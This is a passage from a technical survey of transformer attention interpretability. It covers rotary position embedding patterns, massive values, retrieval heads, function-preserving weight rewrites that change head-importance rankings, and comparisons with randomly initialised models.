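Column 60 thus belongs to pair 60 in the Hugging Face copy of a model but to pair 30 in Meta's copy of the same model. At base 10,000, pair 30 turns once in 471 tokens, while pair 60 takes 35,000. A conversion that skips the reordering makes the model rotate the wrong columns together. llama.cpp's *convert : apply Q/K RoPE permutation in NVFP4 repack path* fixed such a bug in the import of four-bit weights, which had made the affected models produce gibberish. Someone who only compares the columns of two weight files would see no gibberish to alert them to the different ordering.

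### Before and after the rotation

An analyst's hook can capture queries and keys before or after RoPE rotates them, and averaging them after rotation can create a pattern the head didn't learn. Suppose a head produces the same query at every token, with a vector of length 1 in each of its 64 pairs. Before rotation, the average over 4,096 tokens also has length 1 in every pair. After rotation at base 10,000, the vectors in pair 0, which rotates fastest, point in all directions and their average has a length below 0.001, while the average in the slow pair 60 has a length of 0.98. In a plot of the averaged rotated queries, the head would seem to use slow pairs and ignore fast ones, although it treats all pairs alike.

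*TriAttention* (2026), a method for compressing stored keys, uses unrotated vectors for a related reason. Rotation makes queries from different positions point in different directions, so only the most recent ones are useful for predicting the next. To measure how constant a head's queries are before rotation, the paper divides the length of the average query by the average length of the queries, which gives 1 if they never change. About 90 per cent of the heads in Qwen3-8B scored above 0.95, and the average score was almost the same for mathematics, programming and chat. But the measure mainly reflects a head's longest coordinate pairs, so a head with one constant pair of length 10 and 63 freely varying pairs of length 0.3 would score 0.97.

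If a head's queries and keys were completely constant, its lengths and angles would be the same for every pair of tokens, and its score would be a fixed curve over distance:

score at distance p = (1/√d) Σ |q_f||k_f| cos(pθ_f − φ_f)

*TriAttention* calculates this curve from each head's average query and key and compares it with the actual scores at distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. For the first head in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, the correlation was 0.72. Across all heads, the mean was above 0.5 in each of three models. At a correlation of 0.5, distance explains about a quarter of the variation in a head's scores, which leaves much that content could explain. The test text had about 10,000 tokens, so each query supplied at most 14 distances.

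### Slash patterns

Some heads consistently attend a fixed number of places back, which produces a diagonal line in the attention pattern. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this line a slash in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. They looked for heads that give, on average, at least 10 per cent of their attention to the token exactly Δ places back. Using 500 texts of 6,000 tokens each, they found such heads in Gemma-7B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for values of Δ below five.

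Rotary pairs can produce a slash by peaking at the same distance. Suppose a head uses only pairs 0, 4, 8 and 12 at base 10,000, with speeds of 1, 0.56, 0.32 and 0.18. If φ equals the speed in each pair, all four cosines are 1 at distance 1 and sum to 4. The sum is 3.32 at distances 0 and 2, 0.34 at distance 4, and −1.25 at distance 11. If the lengths multiply each cosine by 5 after scaling, a token at distance 2 gets 3 per cent of the preceding token's weight.

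This requires queries and keys that hardly vary from token to token. Cheng and colleagues measured how close the unrotated queries and keys were to rank one, where every token's vector is a multiple of the same vector. In each model's slash heads, the best single direction accounted on average for more than 90 per cent of the squared size of the queries, the keys or both. The queries and keys in other heads varied much more.

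Attention would depend almost entirely on distance if both the queries and the keys were near rank one, but the averages establish this for only one of the two. If the queries are constant but the keys vary, the score still depends on which token the head attends to. Even a share of 90 per cent leaves room for content, because the varying part of a vector can then be a third as long as the constant part.

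A more direct test used random tokens. The diagonal lines persisted, and most of the heads kept more than half of their usual score, so these heads evidently don't depend on meaningful text.

Cheng and colleagues also tested which rotation speeds matter. They divided the 64 pairs into fast (0 to 20), medium (21 to 41) and slow (42 to 63), and left six pairs in one band unrotated at a time. This weakened the slashes most in the fast band and mildly in the medium band, and had the least effect in the slow band. The last result partly follows from how the rotation works, because slow pairs hardly turn over a few tokens, so leaving them unrotated barely changes how nearby tokens compare with one another.

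The paper concludes that slash patterns are intrinsic to the architecture, but the random-token test only shows that the patterns don't depend on the prompt, because both conditions used trained weights. RoPE gives every head in a model the same rotation speeds, yet only some heads are slash heads, and they prefer different distances. The slash heads' constant queries and keys are also learned. In the first layer of Gemma and Llama, the paper traces them to a direction shared by all token embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer), and in Qwen2.5 to large bias terms (constants added to every query and key). One sentence in the paper gives the opposite size comparison for Qwen2.5, presumably by mistake.

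The paper also proves that gradient descent produces a slash head in a small two-layer transformer if the embeddings share a direction and the cosines add up to a sharp peak. The proof assumes that most of the weight matrices are held fixed and that the two layers are trained one after the other. The shared direction and sharp peak can be enough to produce a slash head, but large models might develop slashes in another way.

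### Large values that lower distant scores

The rotary pairs with the largest values are often slow ones. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, studied large pairs mainly in Phi-1, a small model that rotates 32 of the 64 dimensions in each head as 16 pairs. Most of the unusually large pairs were too slow to complete a turn within the model's context of 2,048 tokens. Where the fastest pair was large, φ was usually about 1 radian, which puts that pair's peak at the preceding token.

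Jonasson calls a pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution, calculated from the average query and key, is lower at every distance in the context than at distance zero. This definition leads to two bounds. First, a pair that completed a full turn would return to its starting value, so for a context of P tokens its speed must satisfy:

θ < 2π/P

The second bound concerns φ, measured counterclockwise from the query to the key. Moving to a greater distance rotates the query counterclockwise relative to the key. If φ is less than π, this brings the two arrows closer together and the contribution rises. If φ is more than π, the arrows first move towards opposite directions, and the contribution falls. It returns to its starting value after a rotation of 2φ − 2π, so the context has to end before that:

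φ > π + Pθ/2

The paper prints the cosine as cos(φ + pθ), but its own bound requires the minus sign.

Pair 12 in Phi-1 has a speed of 0.001, so it turns by 2.05 radians over the whole context, and its minimum angle is 4.17. With φ = 4.5, for example, the cosine starts at −0.21, falls to −1 after about 1,360 tokens and rises only to −0.77 by the end. In Llama-2-7B, which has a context of 4,096 tokens, pairs 46 to 63 satisfy the speed bound.

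Jonasson then tested the bounds on three models, counting a pair in one head as an outlier if its average key had a length of at least 6:

| Model | Pairs slow enough | Outliers | Outliers in those pairs | Outliers that also meet the angle bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 634 | 97% | 88% |
| Llama-2-7B | 28% | 1,242 | 95% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 640 | 92% | 66% |

The two bounds together cover only about a tenth of the possible combinations of pair and angle, so these are strong results. Many of the outliers narrowly miss the angle bound, and relaxing it by 0.1 radians raises the last column to 94, 84 and 84 per cent.

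The DeepSeek row contains less evidence than it appears to, because its 640 outliers represent only 40 separate key pairs. All 16 query heads in a layer of that model share one rotary key, which Jonasson counts 16 times.

This kind of offset is useful because fast pairs repeat. In one Phi-1 head, the other pairs sometimes line up again at long distances, which would draw attention to arbitrary faraway tokens. Pair 12 lowers those scores. It also lowers the scores of the nearest 50 tokens, but by about the same amount for each, so their attention weights relative to one another barely change after softmax. Jonasson showed this by leaving pair 12 out of the calculated curve. The natural next test would be to ablate it in the running model.

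The same pair helps explain attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention whatever the text is about. In this head, the sinks are the first token, an end-of-text marker, and the first line break, at position 204. Of more than 800 tokens, only these two have keys that make a positive contribution in pair 12. The pair rotates so slowly that they keep this advantage across the whole context. The slow rotation comes from RoPE, but the difference between these two tokens' keys and the rest had to be learned in training.

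### Which dimensions can a retrieval head do without?

A head that searches for information far back in a text must give the right content a high score at any distance. Fast pairs are poorly suited to this because pθ can be any angle over a wide range of distances, so the same match raises the score at one distance and lowers it at another. *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2025) suggests that training therefore leaves fast dimensions underused in heads that attend over long distances.

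They first trained a toy attention head to find the right value among randomly chosen key-value pairs, once with RoPE and once without. With RoPE, the fast dimensions ended up with small weights. Removing them hardly affected the error, while removing the slow ones raised it sharply. The version without RoPE showed neither effect. This is good evidence that the rotation causes the imbalance, because the two versions differed only in RoPE.

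The second experiment used three language models and questions accompanied by 20 documents, one of which contained the answer. Chiang and Yogatama masked some of the 128 dimensions in each retrieval head, which they defined as a head whose attention from the question and answer went mostly to the documents. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three positions of the right document:

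| Dimensions masked | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| Fastest 16 | 55.0 | 56.9 | 61.3 |
| Fastest 32 | 53.4 | 56.9 | 56.5 |
| Slowest 16 | 27.7 | 46.1 | 19.9 |
| Slowest 32 | 15.2 | 36.6 | 0.6 |

A quarter of the dimensions in these heads can be removed without lowering accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points. In Llama, masking the slowest 16 dimensions reduced accuracy from 60.5 to 13.8 per cent when the answer was in the first document, but slightly raised it when the answer was in the last, next to the question. The Llama result fits an explanation based on distance. The Qwen2.5 result fits less well, because accuracy fell to about 20 per cent wherever the answer was.

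The terms "fastest" and "slowest" apply only if the dimensions are ordered by speed, as the paper says in a footnote. Anyone repeating the experiment on a model in split storage has to reorder the columns first. Otherwise, masking the first 16 columns would remove one member of each pair from 0 to 15 instead of both members of pairs 0 to 7.

The results apply only to retrieval heads. Slash heads rely most on these fast pairs, so removing them from every head to save computation would probably damage attention to nearby tokens.

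### Do massive values carry contextual knowledge?

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) attribute a more specific function to the large values in slow pairs in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. They measure the size of every query and key column over a whole text and call a column massive if its size is more than five times the average for its head. Massive columns appeared in the queries and keys of every RoPE model they examined, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models, and often in similar places in different heads. They did not find this pattern in value vectors, or in GPT-2, OPT and two other models without RoPE.

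RoPE explains well why independent heads have massive values in the same columns, a pattern Jin and colleagues find counterintuitive. RoPE rotates a given column at the same speed in every head. They also report two mirrored clusters, one in each half of the head. These are a single group of pairs, which appears as two clusters because split storage puts the two columns of each pair in different halves. Interleaved storage would show one cluster.

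Value vectors lack the pattern, presumably because RoPE doesn't rotate them. In *RoVE*, García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026) trained GPT-2 models in which RoPE rotates the value vectors too, so that the information a token passes on also depends on distance. If rotation determines where massive values appear, the value vectors in those models might also show aligned large columns.

The size of the massive values must come from training, because rotation doesn't change a vector's length. Jin and colleagues found nearly the same pattern before and after rotation and draw the same conclusion.

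They claim that massive values matter much more for contextual knowledge, meaning information in the prompt, than for facts the model learned in training. To test this, they replaced the largest entry of each query and key with an average while the model read the prompt. The table shows accuracy before and after the replacement, in per cent. In the passkey task, the model must find a code hidden in up to 128 tokens of text.

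| Model | Maths problems | Film reviews | Passkey | City facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 → 15.1 | 94.7 → 1.8 | 100 → 2 | 99.7 → 76.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9 → 4.0 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 100 → 9 | 99.4 → 88.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 → 16.1 | 96.8 → 6.5 | 100 → 9 | 97.7 → 81.5 |

Tasks that depend on the prompt clearly suffer more, but the film-review scores suggest a broader failure. The model only has to decide whether a review is positive or negative, so if it had merely lost track of the review, it should still score about 50 per cent by guessing. Scores of 2 to 11 per cent probably mean that it no longer gave usable answers. The paper's measurements support this, since they show that Llama's text for this task became highly repetitive.

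The models' recall of facts is also less robust than it looks. The city questions have yes-or-no answers, so accuracy should be compared with guessing, and the models lost between 23 and 47 per cent of their advantage over it. Any general damage to attention would also hurt maths more than these short questions, because maths problems require a long chain of correct steps.

The control has a similar weakness. Jin and colleagues replaced the smallest entries instead of the largest, and this had almost no effect. Removing one column in which a query and a key both have the value 10 lowers their dot product by 100, while removing 20 columns in which both have the value 0.1 lowers it by only 0.2. A better control would disturb other pairs enough to change the scores as much as replacing the largest entries does.

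In an experiment with false context, the prompt stated, for instance, that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, and asked whether it was still in the United States. The intact models were right about half the time, and the disrupted models did better, apparently because they ignored the false statement. This result is harder to attribute to general damage, which wouldn't normally improve accuracy. But a model that can no longer direct its attention to the right part of the prompt would also ignore the statement, whether or not the massive values represent the statement's meaning.

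Jin and colleagues argue that the massive values represent meaning because slow pairs are the least affected by position. Three of the rotary findings count against this. If slowness were the reason, the slowest pair should have the largest values, but in Phi-1 the bands centre on pair 12, which is faster than pairs 13, 14 and 15. Matching content would also require a small φ, so that a query and a matching key point the same way, but most outliers have φ above π. Finally, Jonasson found that the larger a pair is, the less its angle varies between tokens, so the angles of the largest pairs carry little information about any particular token.

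Small variations in a large pair can still matter. If the query and key both have length 10 in a pair, changing the key's angle by 0.1 radians can change the scaled score by 0.88, enough to multiply a token's weight by 2.4. Massive values could therefore have a mainly positional role and still carry some content.

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) removes RoPE from trained models and then trains them briefly without it. The models can still find information in texts twice as long as their original context, so they don't need rotation to use the prompt. But the further training may change how they use their queries and keys, so this result doesn't show what the massive values did in the original models.

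Changing the base would help distinguish between the two explanations. Suppose someone trained two models on the same texts of 4,096 tokens, one with base 10,000 and one with base 500,000. Under Jonasson's account, the outliers should begin at about pair 46 in the first model and pair 32 in the second, with angles above the bound in both. If the massive values mainly represent meaning, the slowest pairs should dominate in both models, and there is no reason to expect angles above the bound.

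### What a rotary pattern is evidence for

RoPE supplies a fixed set of cosines, which are the same in an untrained model. Training determines the amplitude of each cosine in a given head and the distance at which it peaks. A positional role can therefore be learned and useful even though RoPE determines its shape, as in the two position-based heads of Gemma 7B.

| Observation | Conclusion the evidence supports | Conclusion that goes too far |
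|---|---|---|
| Two bands of large values, half a head apart | One group of rotary pairs is large | Two groups of dimensions do separate jobs |
| A diagonal line at a fixed distance | Training gave this head a preferred distance | The architecture alone produces the line |
| Large slow pairs with φ above the bound | These pairs lower the scores of distant tokens | The model's behaviour depends on this offset |
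| Retrieval heads work without their fast pairs | These heads don't need them for this task | The model doesn't need them |
| Tasks that use the prompt fail without massive values | Normal attention to the prompt depends on them | They store the meaning of the prompt |

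## Does the result survive rewriting the same model?

Swapping two heads changes a model's weights but not its output. Attention layers also allow continuous changes that alter the numbers inside a head while the model computes the same function. These changes make a good test of any measurement taken inside a head. The analyst rewrites the weights, confirms that the outputs haven't changed, and measures again. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, state the principle behind the test: a quantity that changes under such a rewrite is a property of one particular set of weights, not of the model's function.

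### Rewriting values and outputs

Query head i, which uses KV head j, contributes Oᵢ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vⱼ xₛ. Take any invertible matrix S of size 128 by 128, which means that another matrix, S⁻¹, reverses its effect. Replace Vⱼ with SVⱼ and Oᵢ with OᵢS⁻¹. The attention weights are single numbers, so S can move outside the sum, where it cancels:

OᵢS⁻¹ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) SVⱼ xₛ = OᵢS⁻¹S Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vⱼ xₛ = Oᵢ Σₛ Aᵢ(t,s) Vⱼ xₛ

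In the toy layer with two heads, head 0 produces (1, 2) and writes (1, 2, 3, 4) to the residual stream. If S adds the second number to the first, the head produces (3, 2) instead. Its new output block has the rows (1, −1), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 2), so it still writes (1, 2, 3, 4).

Measurements on single value coordinates change under this rewrite. Setting the head's first number to zero removes (1, 0, 1, 0) from the layer's output before the rewrite and (3, 0, 3, 0) after it. A claim that "dimension 17 of this head" stores a certain fact therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, unless there is a separate reason to prefer them.

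Rewriting the model also changes the length of the vector that enters the output projection. For head 0, it rises from 2.2 to 3.6, overtaking head 1's 3.2. But the vectors that the two heads write to the residual stream keep their lengths. This is a reason to judge a head's strength by what it writes rather than by the pre-projection vector that *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* uses.

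An analyst can also change some constants without changing what the model computes, as Morrow (2026) shows in *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*. Many models add a bias to their keys and values. Without RoPE, a key bias adds the same amount to every token's score, and softmax cancels it. With RoPE, the key bias has an effect because it rotates with the token's position. A value bias passes through the head unchanged because the attention weights sum to one, so the analyst can delete it and add its effect to the bias of the output projection.

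Moving the value bias changes the result of zero ablation, because setting the head's output to zero removes the bias in the original model but not in the rewritten one. Replacing the output with its average gives the same result in both, which supports Heimersheim and Nanda's preference for the average.

### Rewriting queries and keys

Without RoPE, queries and keys can be rewritten as freely as values and outputs. For any invertible matrix T, replacing Qᵢ with TQᵢ and Kⱼ with (Tᵀ)⁻¹Kⱼ, where Tᵀ is the transpose of T, leaves every score the same because the two changes cancel in the dot product.

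RoPE puts a rotation between the query and the key. Write R(p) for the matrix that turns each rotary pair by p times its speed. The score at distance p is then, apart from the division by √d:

R(p)Qᵢxₜ · Kⱼxₛ

After the rewrite it becomes:

R(p)TQᵢxₜ · (Tᵀ)⁻¹Kⱼxₛ = T⁻¹R(p)TQᵢxₜ · Kⱼxₛ

The two agree for all inputs only if T⁻¹R(p)T = R(p) at every distance, which means that applying T and rotating must give the same result in either order. Because the pairs turn at different speeds, T cannot mix one pair with another. Within a pair, only rotations and uniform scaling commute with every rotation.

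Two changes remain possible in each pair. The analyst can turn the query and key arrows by the same angle, and can lengthen the query arrow by some factor while shortening the key arrow by the same factor. Neither change affects the pair's contribution to the score, |q||k| cos(pθ − φ).

Stretching only one axis of a pair does change the attention score at some distances. Suppose the query is (1, 0) and the key is (0, 1), and someone doubles the first coordinate of all queries and halves the first coordinate of all keys. At distance zero, the score stays 0. At a distance where the pair has made a quarter turn, the score rises from 1 to 2.

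Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that these lists are complete for MHA with RoPE. If two such layers compute the same function, one can be turned into the other by reordering heads, changing value coordinates with an invertible matrix, and scaling and rotating rotary pairs. The proof assumes that the weight matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key products at all distances. These assumptions hold for almost all possible weights. The proof covers only the attention layer, and other parts of a model allow other rewrites.

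Models that depart from standard RoPE need their own list of permitted rewrites. In Phi-1, for example, T may freely mix the 32 dimensions of each head that RoPE doesn't rotate. Other models normalise queries and keys before scoring them, which also changes the list.

### What GQA changes

If an analyst changes Kⱼ in a GQA model, every query head in the group needs the matching change, so the group shares one T. It also shares one S, because all the output blocks in the group have to reverse the same change to Vⱼ. Bento and Seabra (2026) apply this rule in *Gauge Quant*, where all the query heads that share a KV head use the same rotation of its value coordinates.

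Morrow counts how many parameters these rewrites leave free, meaning how many independent numbers one can change without affecting the output. Without RoPE, T has 128² free entries. With RoPE, it has an angle and a scale for each of 64 pairs, or 128 numbers. A layer with the dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B would have the following totals:

| Design | Free query-key parameters | Free value-output parameters |
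|---|---|---|
| Neither GQA nor RoPE | 32 × 128² = 524,288 | 524,288 |
| GQA only | 8 × 128² = 131,072 | 131,072 |
| RoPE only | 32 × 128 = 4,096 | 524,288 |
| Both, as in Llama-3.1-8B | 8 × 128 = 1,024 | 131,072 |

Morrow's example, Llama-2-70B, uses both features, but the figure given for it (131,072) includes only the effect of GQA. The paper's formula for both features gives 1,024.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the value coordinates have 128 times as many free parameters as the queries and keys, so a claim about a single rotary pair can be meaningful in a way that a claim about a single value dimension is not. The queries and keys have only 1,024 free parameters for about 21 million weights, but even one free scale per KV head can change a ranking.

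### Running the test

For Llama-3.1-8B, the analyst draws a random invertible matrix for each KV head, multiplies the value matrix by it, and multiplies the four output blocks by its inverse. For each rotary pair, the analyst draws an angle and a scale, applies both to the queries of all four heads, then rotates the keys by the same angle and divides them by the scale. Confusing interleaved with split storage would pair the wrong columns and change the model's output, so comparing outputs before and after the rewrite will expose the mistake.

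Rounding prevents the rewritten model's outputs from matching the original's exactly. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, audits language and image models this way and checks the outputs first. The largest difference in any logit (a raw output score, before softmax) was 0.0065, in GPT-2-medium, where no prediction changed. Predictions changed in only one of the attention audits, on GPT-2-large, where 0.05 per cent of them differed. If the outputs differ by more than rounding error, the audit is invalid, because any difference found later might come from a change in the function.

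The test also requires full precision. Quantization, which stores weights in fewer bits to save memory, rounds each coordinate separately, so two equivalent sets of weights can lose different amounts of information. Bento and Seabra learn rotations of the value and feed-forward coordinates that reduce this loss of information. For a small Qwen2.5 model at full precision, perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 9.56 with or without the rotations. With four-bit weights, it was 27.69 without them and 16.76 with them. These figures come from a single 2,048-token passage, but they show that such rewrites are already used in practical engineering.

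### Ranking heads by gradient

Pruning makes a model smaller by removing heads that seem unimportant. One way to score a head's importance is to compute the gradient of each of its weights, which is the rate at which the model's error changes as that weight changes. The score is the norm of these gradients (the square root of the sum of their squares).

Suppose a query weight of 2 and a key weight of 3 affect the model only through their product, 6, and the error rises by 1 for every unit of that product. The gradient is 3 for the query weight and 2 for the key weight, so the gradient norm is 3.6. If we multiply the query weight by 10 and divide the key weight by 10, the product is still 6, but the gradients become 0.3 and 20, and the norm becomes 20. The head's score has risen more than fivefold even though the head does exactly what it did before.

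In general, let g_Q and g_K be the norms of a head's query and key gradients. If the analyst multiplies the queries by c and divides the keys by c, the score becomes:

score = √(g_Q²/c² + g_K²c²)

Rescaling can give a head any score from √(2 g_Q g_K) upward. Kim uses this to prove that rescaling can produce any ranking of the heads. If the target scores are in the desired order and all exceed the highest of the heads' minimum scores, every head can reach its target with a suitable c. The proof requires nonzero gradients and heads that can be rescaled independently. Under GQA, the query heads in a group share one scale, so the proof applies to whole KV groups.

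Kim applied this construction to DistilBERT, a small text model. Factors between 0.159 and 4.53 exactly reversed the ranking of the 12 heads in one layer without changing any prediction.

The main experiment consisted of 66 audits on seven models trained for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. In each audit, Kim rescaled either the queries and keys or the values and output blocks of one 12-head layer, by factors from 0.125 to 10. Kim then compared the three heads with the largest gradient norms before and after rescaling. In the median audit, only one of the three heads stayed on the list. The median overlap is the same for two random sets of three heads out of 12.

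Stronger rescaling changes the rankings more. In a further 324 audits of DistilBERT, the overlap averaged 0.79 with factors between 0.5 and 2, and 0.51 with factors between 0.125 and 10. Random choice would average 0.25, so the rankings keep some information even under strong rescaling.

### One model, two pruned versions

Kim took an ELECTRA model that classifies film reviews with 95.18 per cent accuracy and made a second version by rescaling the queries and keys in every layer. The two versions made the same predictions on all 128 reviews used for the check. Kim then ranked all 144 heads of each version by gradient and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads from each.

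The two lists shared 18 heads and differed in four. After pruning, one version scored 50.92 per cent, no better than guessing, and the other scored 94.84 per cent. The failed version had lost every head in the last layer, while the successful one had kept heads 1 and 8 of that layer.

The gradient ranking failed with the original weights and succeeded with the rewritten ones, so an arbitrary change of scale happened to repair a ranking that was already poor for this model. The case therefore doesn't show that rescaling ruins an otherwise reliable method. Its gap was also the largest in 14 such comparisons. With factors between 0.5 and 2, the gap was 17.9 points for a RoBERTa model that detects paraphrases but less than one point for one that classifies film reviews.

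Grouped-query attention (GQA) does not remove the problem. Kim tested TinyLlama, in which 32 query heads share four key-value (KV) heads, using one factor per KV head. The median overlap between the two versions' three highest-ranked heads was one half. In at least half of the audits, the two versions' lists of three heads to prune shared no heads.

### How far this affects published rankings

Ordinary models are much better balanced than Kim's rewritten ones. The eight public models Kim measured would need scaling factors between 0.837 and 1.077 to give the two matrices in each pair equal norms, which is well inside the mildest range tested. In one RoBERTa experiment, repeated pruning ended at 89.2 per cent accuracy from the original weights and 88.2 per cent from balanced ones. The theorem shows that a raw gradient ranking is not a property of the function, but these results give little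 reason to think every published ranking of an unmodified model is badly out of order. The risk is greater when an earlier step, such as preparing the model for quantization, has rescaled its weights.

Many published head scores also avoid the problem because they use a different gradient. Kim cites the pruning method of Michel and colleagues, which multiplies each head's output by a number, initially 1, and takes the derivative with respect to that number. A rewrite doesn't change the head's contribution to the residual stream, so it doesn't change this derivative either.

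Kim tests three other remedies:

- Ablate each head and measure how far the model's logits change.
- Multiply the norm of each weight matrix by the norm of its gradient. In the example above, this gives 2 × 3 = 6 for the query weight before rescaling and 20 × 0.3 = 6 after it.
- Balance each pair of matrices to equal norms before computing the gradients.

All three selected the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 audits. However, the second and third protect only against changes of scale, and the values also allow arbitrary mixing of coordinates. For pairs of matrices that affect the model only through their product, Kim derives a gradient score that no invertible rewrite can change. It scores the product as a whole, not individual dimensions.

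Balancing guarantees that pruning by the ranking removes the same heads from both versions of the ELECTRA model, but those may still be the wrong ones to remove.

### Which measurements survive?

Yao and colleagues show how geometric measurements can fail even with RoPE. For example, the keys (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), each made of two rotary pairs, have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first pair in every key and dividing it by three in every query leaves all the attention scores unchanged, but the keys become (3, 0, 1, 0) and (3, 0, −1, 0), and their similarity rises to 0.8.

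This matters for KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys that are similar to others. It could discard different tokens in two equivalent versions of a model, though Yao and colleagues do not dispute that it works. They propose comparing two keys by how much a query's score would change if one key replaced the other, with the change squared and averaged over the queries. This average stays the same under every permitted rewrite of the model.

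| Measurement | Does it survive? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores and weights | Yes | The changes to queries and keys cancel |
| The vector a head writes to the residual stream | Yes, apart from a movable value bias | S and S⁻¹ cancel |
| Effect of ablating a whole head | Yes, with average ablation | The rest of the model receives the same input |
| The products OᵢVⱼ and, at each distance, of Qᵢ, R(p) and Kⱼ | Yes | They contain no free coordinates |
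| A rotary pair's contribution to a score | Yes | RoPE prevents mixing between pairs |
| A single value coordinate | No | S can mix it with the other 127 |
| A single query or key coordinate | No | Rotation mixes it with the other member of its pair |
| Lengths of keys and cosines between them | No | Each pair can have its own scale |
| Norms of separate weight matrices | No | One can grow while the other shrinks |
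| Raw gradient norms | No | They change in the opposite direction to the weights |

Several earlier results need only a small correction. Jonasson's rotary outliers, for example, are pairs with unusually long keys, but a rewrite can shorten those keys and lengthen the queries to compensate. This does not change the product of the two lengths or the angle φ, so a definition based on them would avoid the problem.

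The result from a linear detector trained on all 128 value coordinates of a head can also survive the rewriting. If S mixes the coordinates, training can find new detector weights that reverse the mixing. The usual penalty on large weights makes the result somewhat sensitive to scale, but much less sensitive than a result based on a single coordinate.

### The objection from training

Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of weights, whose coordinates are facts about the model people use. But they point out that these facts describe the weights together with the training procedure. A researcher who claims anything more general has to show that the pattern also appears in other training runs.

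Training may favour some coordinates. Weight decay, a common rule that shrinks weights during training, treats rotated versions of a matrix alike but not stretched ones. The optimiser can matter too. Morrow proves that the difference QQᵀ − KKᵀ never changes in a head without RoPE under infinitely small steps of plain gradient descent. In a small model trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent kept this difference nearly constant, but AdamW, a version of Adam, did not.

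Morrow then repeated the AdamW run, rebalancing the queries and keys every 200 steps without changing their product. The loss followed essentially the same course. This is a single small experiment, but it suggests that the optimiser can leave a reproducible pattern in the weights that doesn't improve the model's performance, which would make the pattern an effect of training but not a learned function.

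### What the test cannot detect

Rewriting a model can expose a faulty measurement only if the measurement depends on the coordinates the rewrite changes. If an analyst mistakes half a head for a whole one, mixing the two halves of the head's value coordinates will usually change the result and reveal the error. The same rewrite won't reveal that an analyst has mistaken a block of the layer's output for a head, because it leaves the residual stream unchanged. Reordering the heads would reveal that mistake.

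Patterns that the architecture imposes pass every version of the test. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads 4 to 7 share a value matrix, so a permitted rewrite has to give all four the same new one. If their outputs were identical before the rewrite, they will be identical afterwards. Rewriting also doesn't change the similarity measure that O'Neill and colleagues use, yet the shared keys still affect its value. An untrained model with the same KV groups would also pass. A pattern must therefore survive a rewrite to support a claim about what the model computes, but surviving doesn't show that the model learned it.

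## Comparing with untrained models, other training runs and random groupings

To find out what training contributed to a pattern, an analyst has to compare the model with something else. Four comparisons are common, and each rules out a different explanation:

| The analyst compares the finding with | Explanation this can rule out | What passes anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The same architecture with random weights | The design, the text or the analysis method produces the pattern without training | Side effects of training that serve no purpose |
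| Copies trained from other random starting weights | The pattern is an accident of one training run | Patterns the design imposes, which return in every run |
| Random groupings of the same dimensions | Any division of the layer would look the same | Heads that differ from random groups only because of the wiring |
| Random heads from the same layers | Removing any heads there would have had this effect | Heads that matter but have the wrong label |

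### What random weights can produce

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the features that sparse autoencoders extract. They trained autoencoders on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions of each model:

- the model as it was before any training
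- a version with random weights, drawn to match the mean and variance of each trained matrix
- a similar version that kept the trained word embeddings
- a control with trained weights, in which every token arrived as fresh random noise, so no word had a stable representation

For each autoencoder, Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features. A language model read passages that activated a feature and wrote an explanation of the feature. It then saw new passages with some tokens marked, and used the explanation to judge whether the marked tokens were the ones that activated the feature. The score is 1 for perfect judgement and 0.5 for guessing.

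In Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and its random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. In the smallest models, the random versions scored noticeably lower than the trained ones, and an earlier study of one-layer transformers also found a clear gap. The score can therefore separate trained from random models, but it did so least well in the largest model, where researchers would most like to rely on it.

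A random network still turns the same word into much the same vector each time, so a feature that responds only to "Tuesday" is easy to explain and requires no training. Heap and colleagues detected this kind of feature by measuring the entropy of a feature's activity over different tokens. The entropy is zero if the feature responds to one token, and 2.08 (using natural logarithms) if it responds equally to eight. It rose in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the random ones. The trained features were therefore more abstract, but the average score did not reflect the difference. The same caution applies to an attention head that a language model has labelled from examples.

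Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named their paper, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They ran 300 film reviews through a BERT model (an older text model) with random weights and looked for correlations between its internal activity and whether a review was positive. Several combinations of layer and component passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05. This is an easy case because a correction for multiple tests removes these correlations. An analyst who tests all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B at that threshold should expect about 51 false positives, and the simplest correction lowers the threshold to 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005.

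They also trained a simple classifier on the random model's activity, and it predicted sentiment better than chance. Correcting for multiple tests does not explain this result away. Words such as "awful" probably leave a recognisable trace even after random mixing, so the classifier found real information that was already in the text. The right baseline for a detector trained on a head's output is therefore the same detector's score on a random model, which may be well above 50 per cent.

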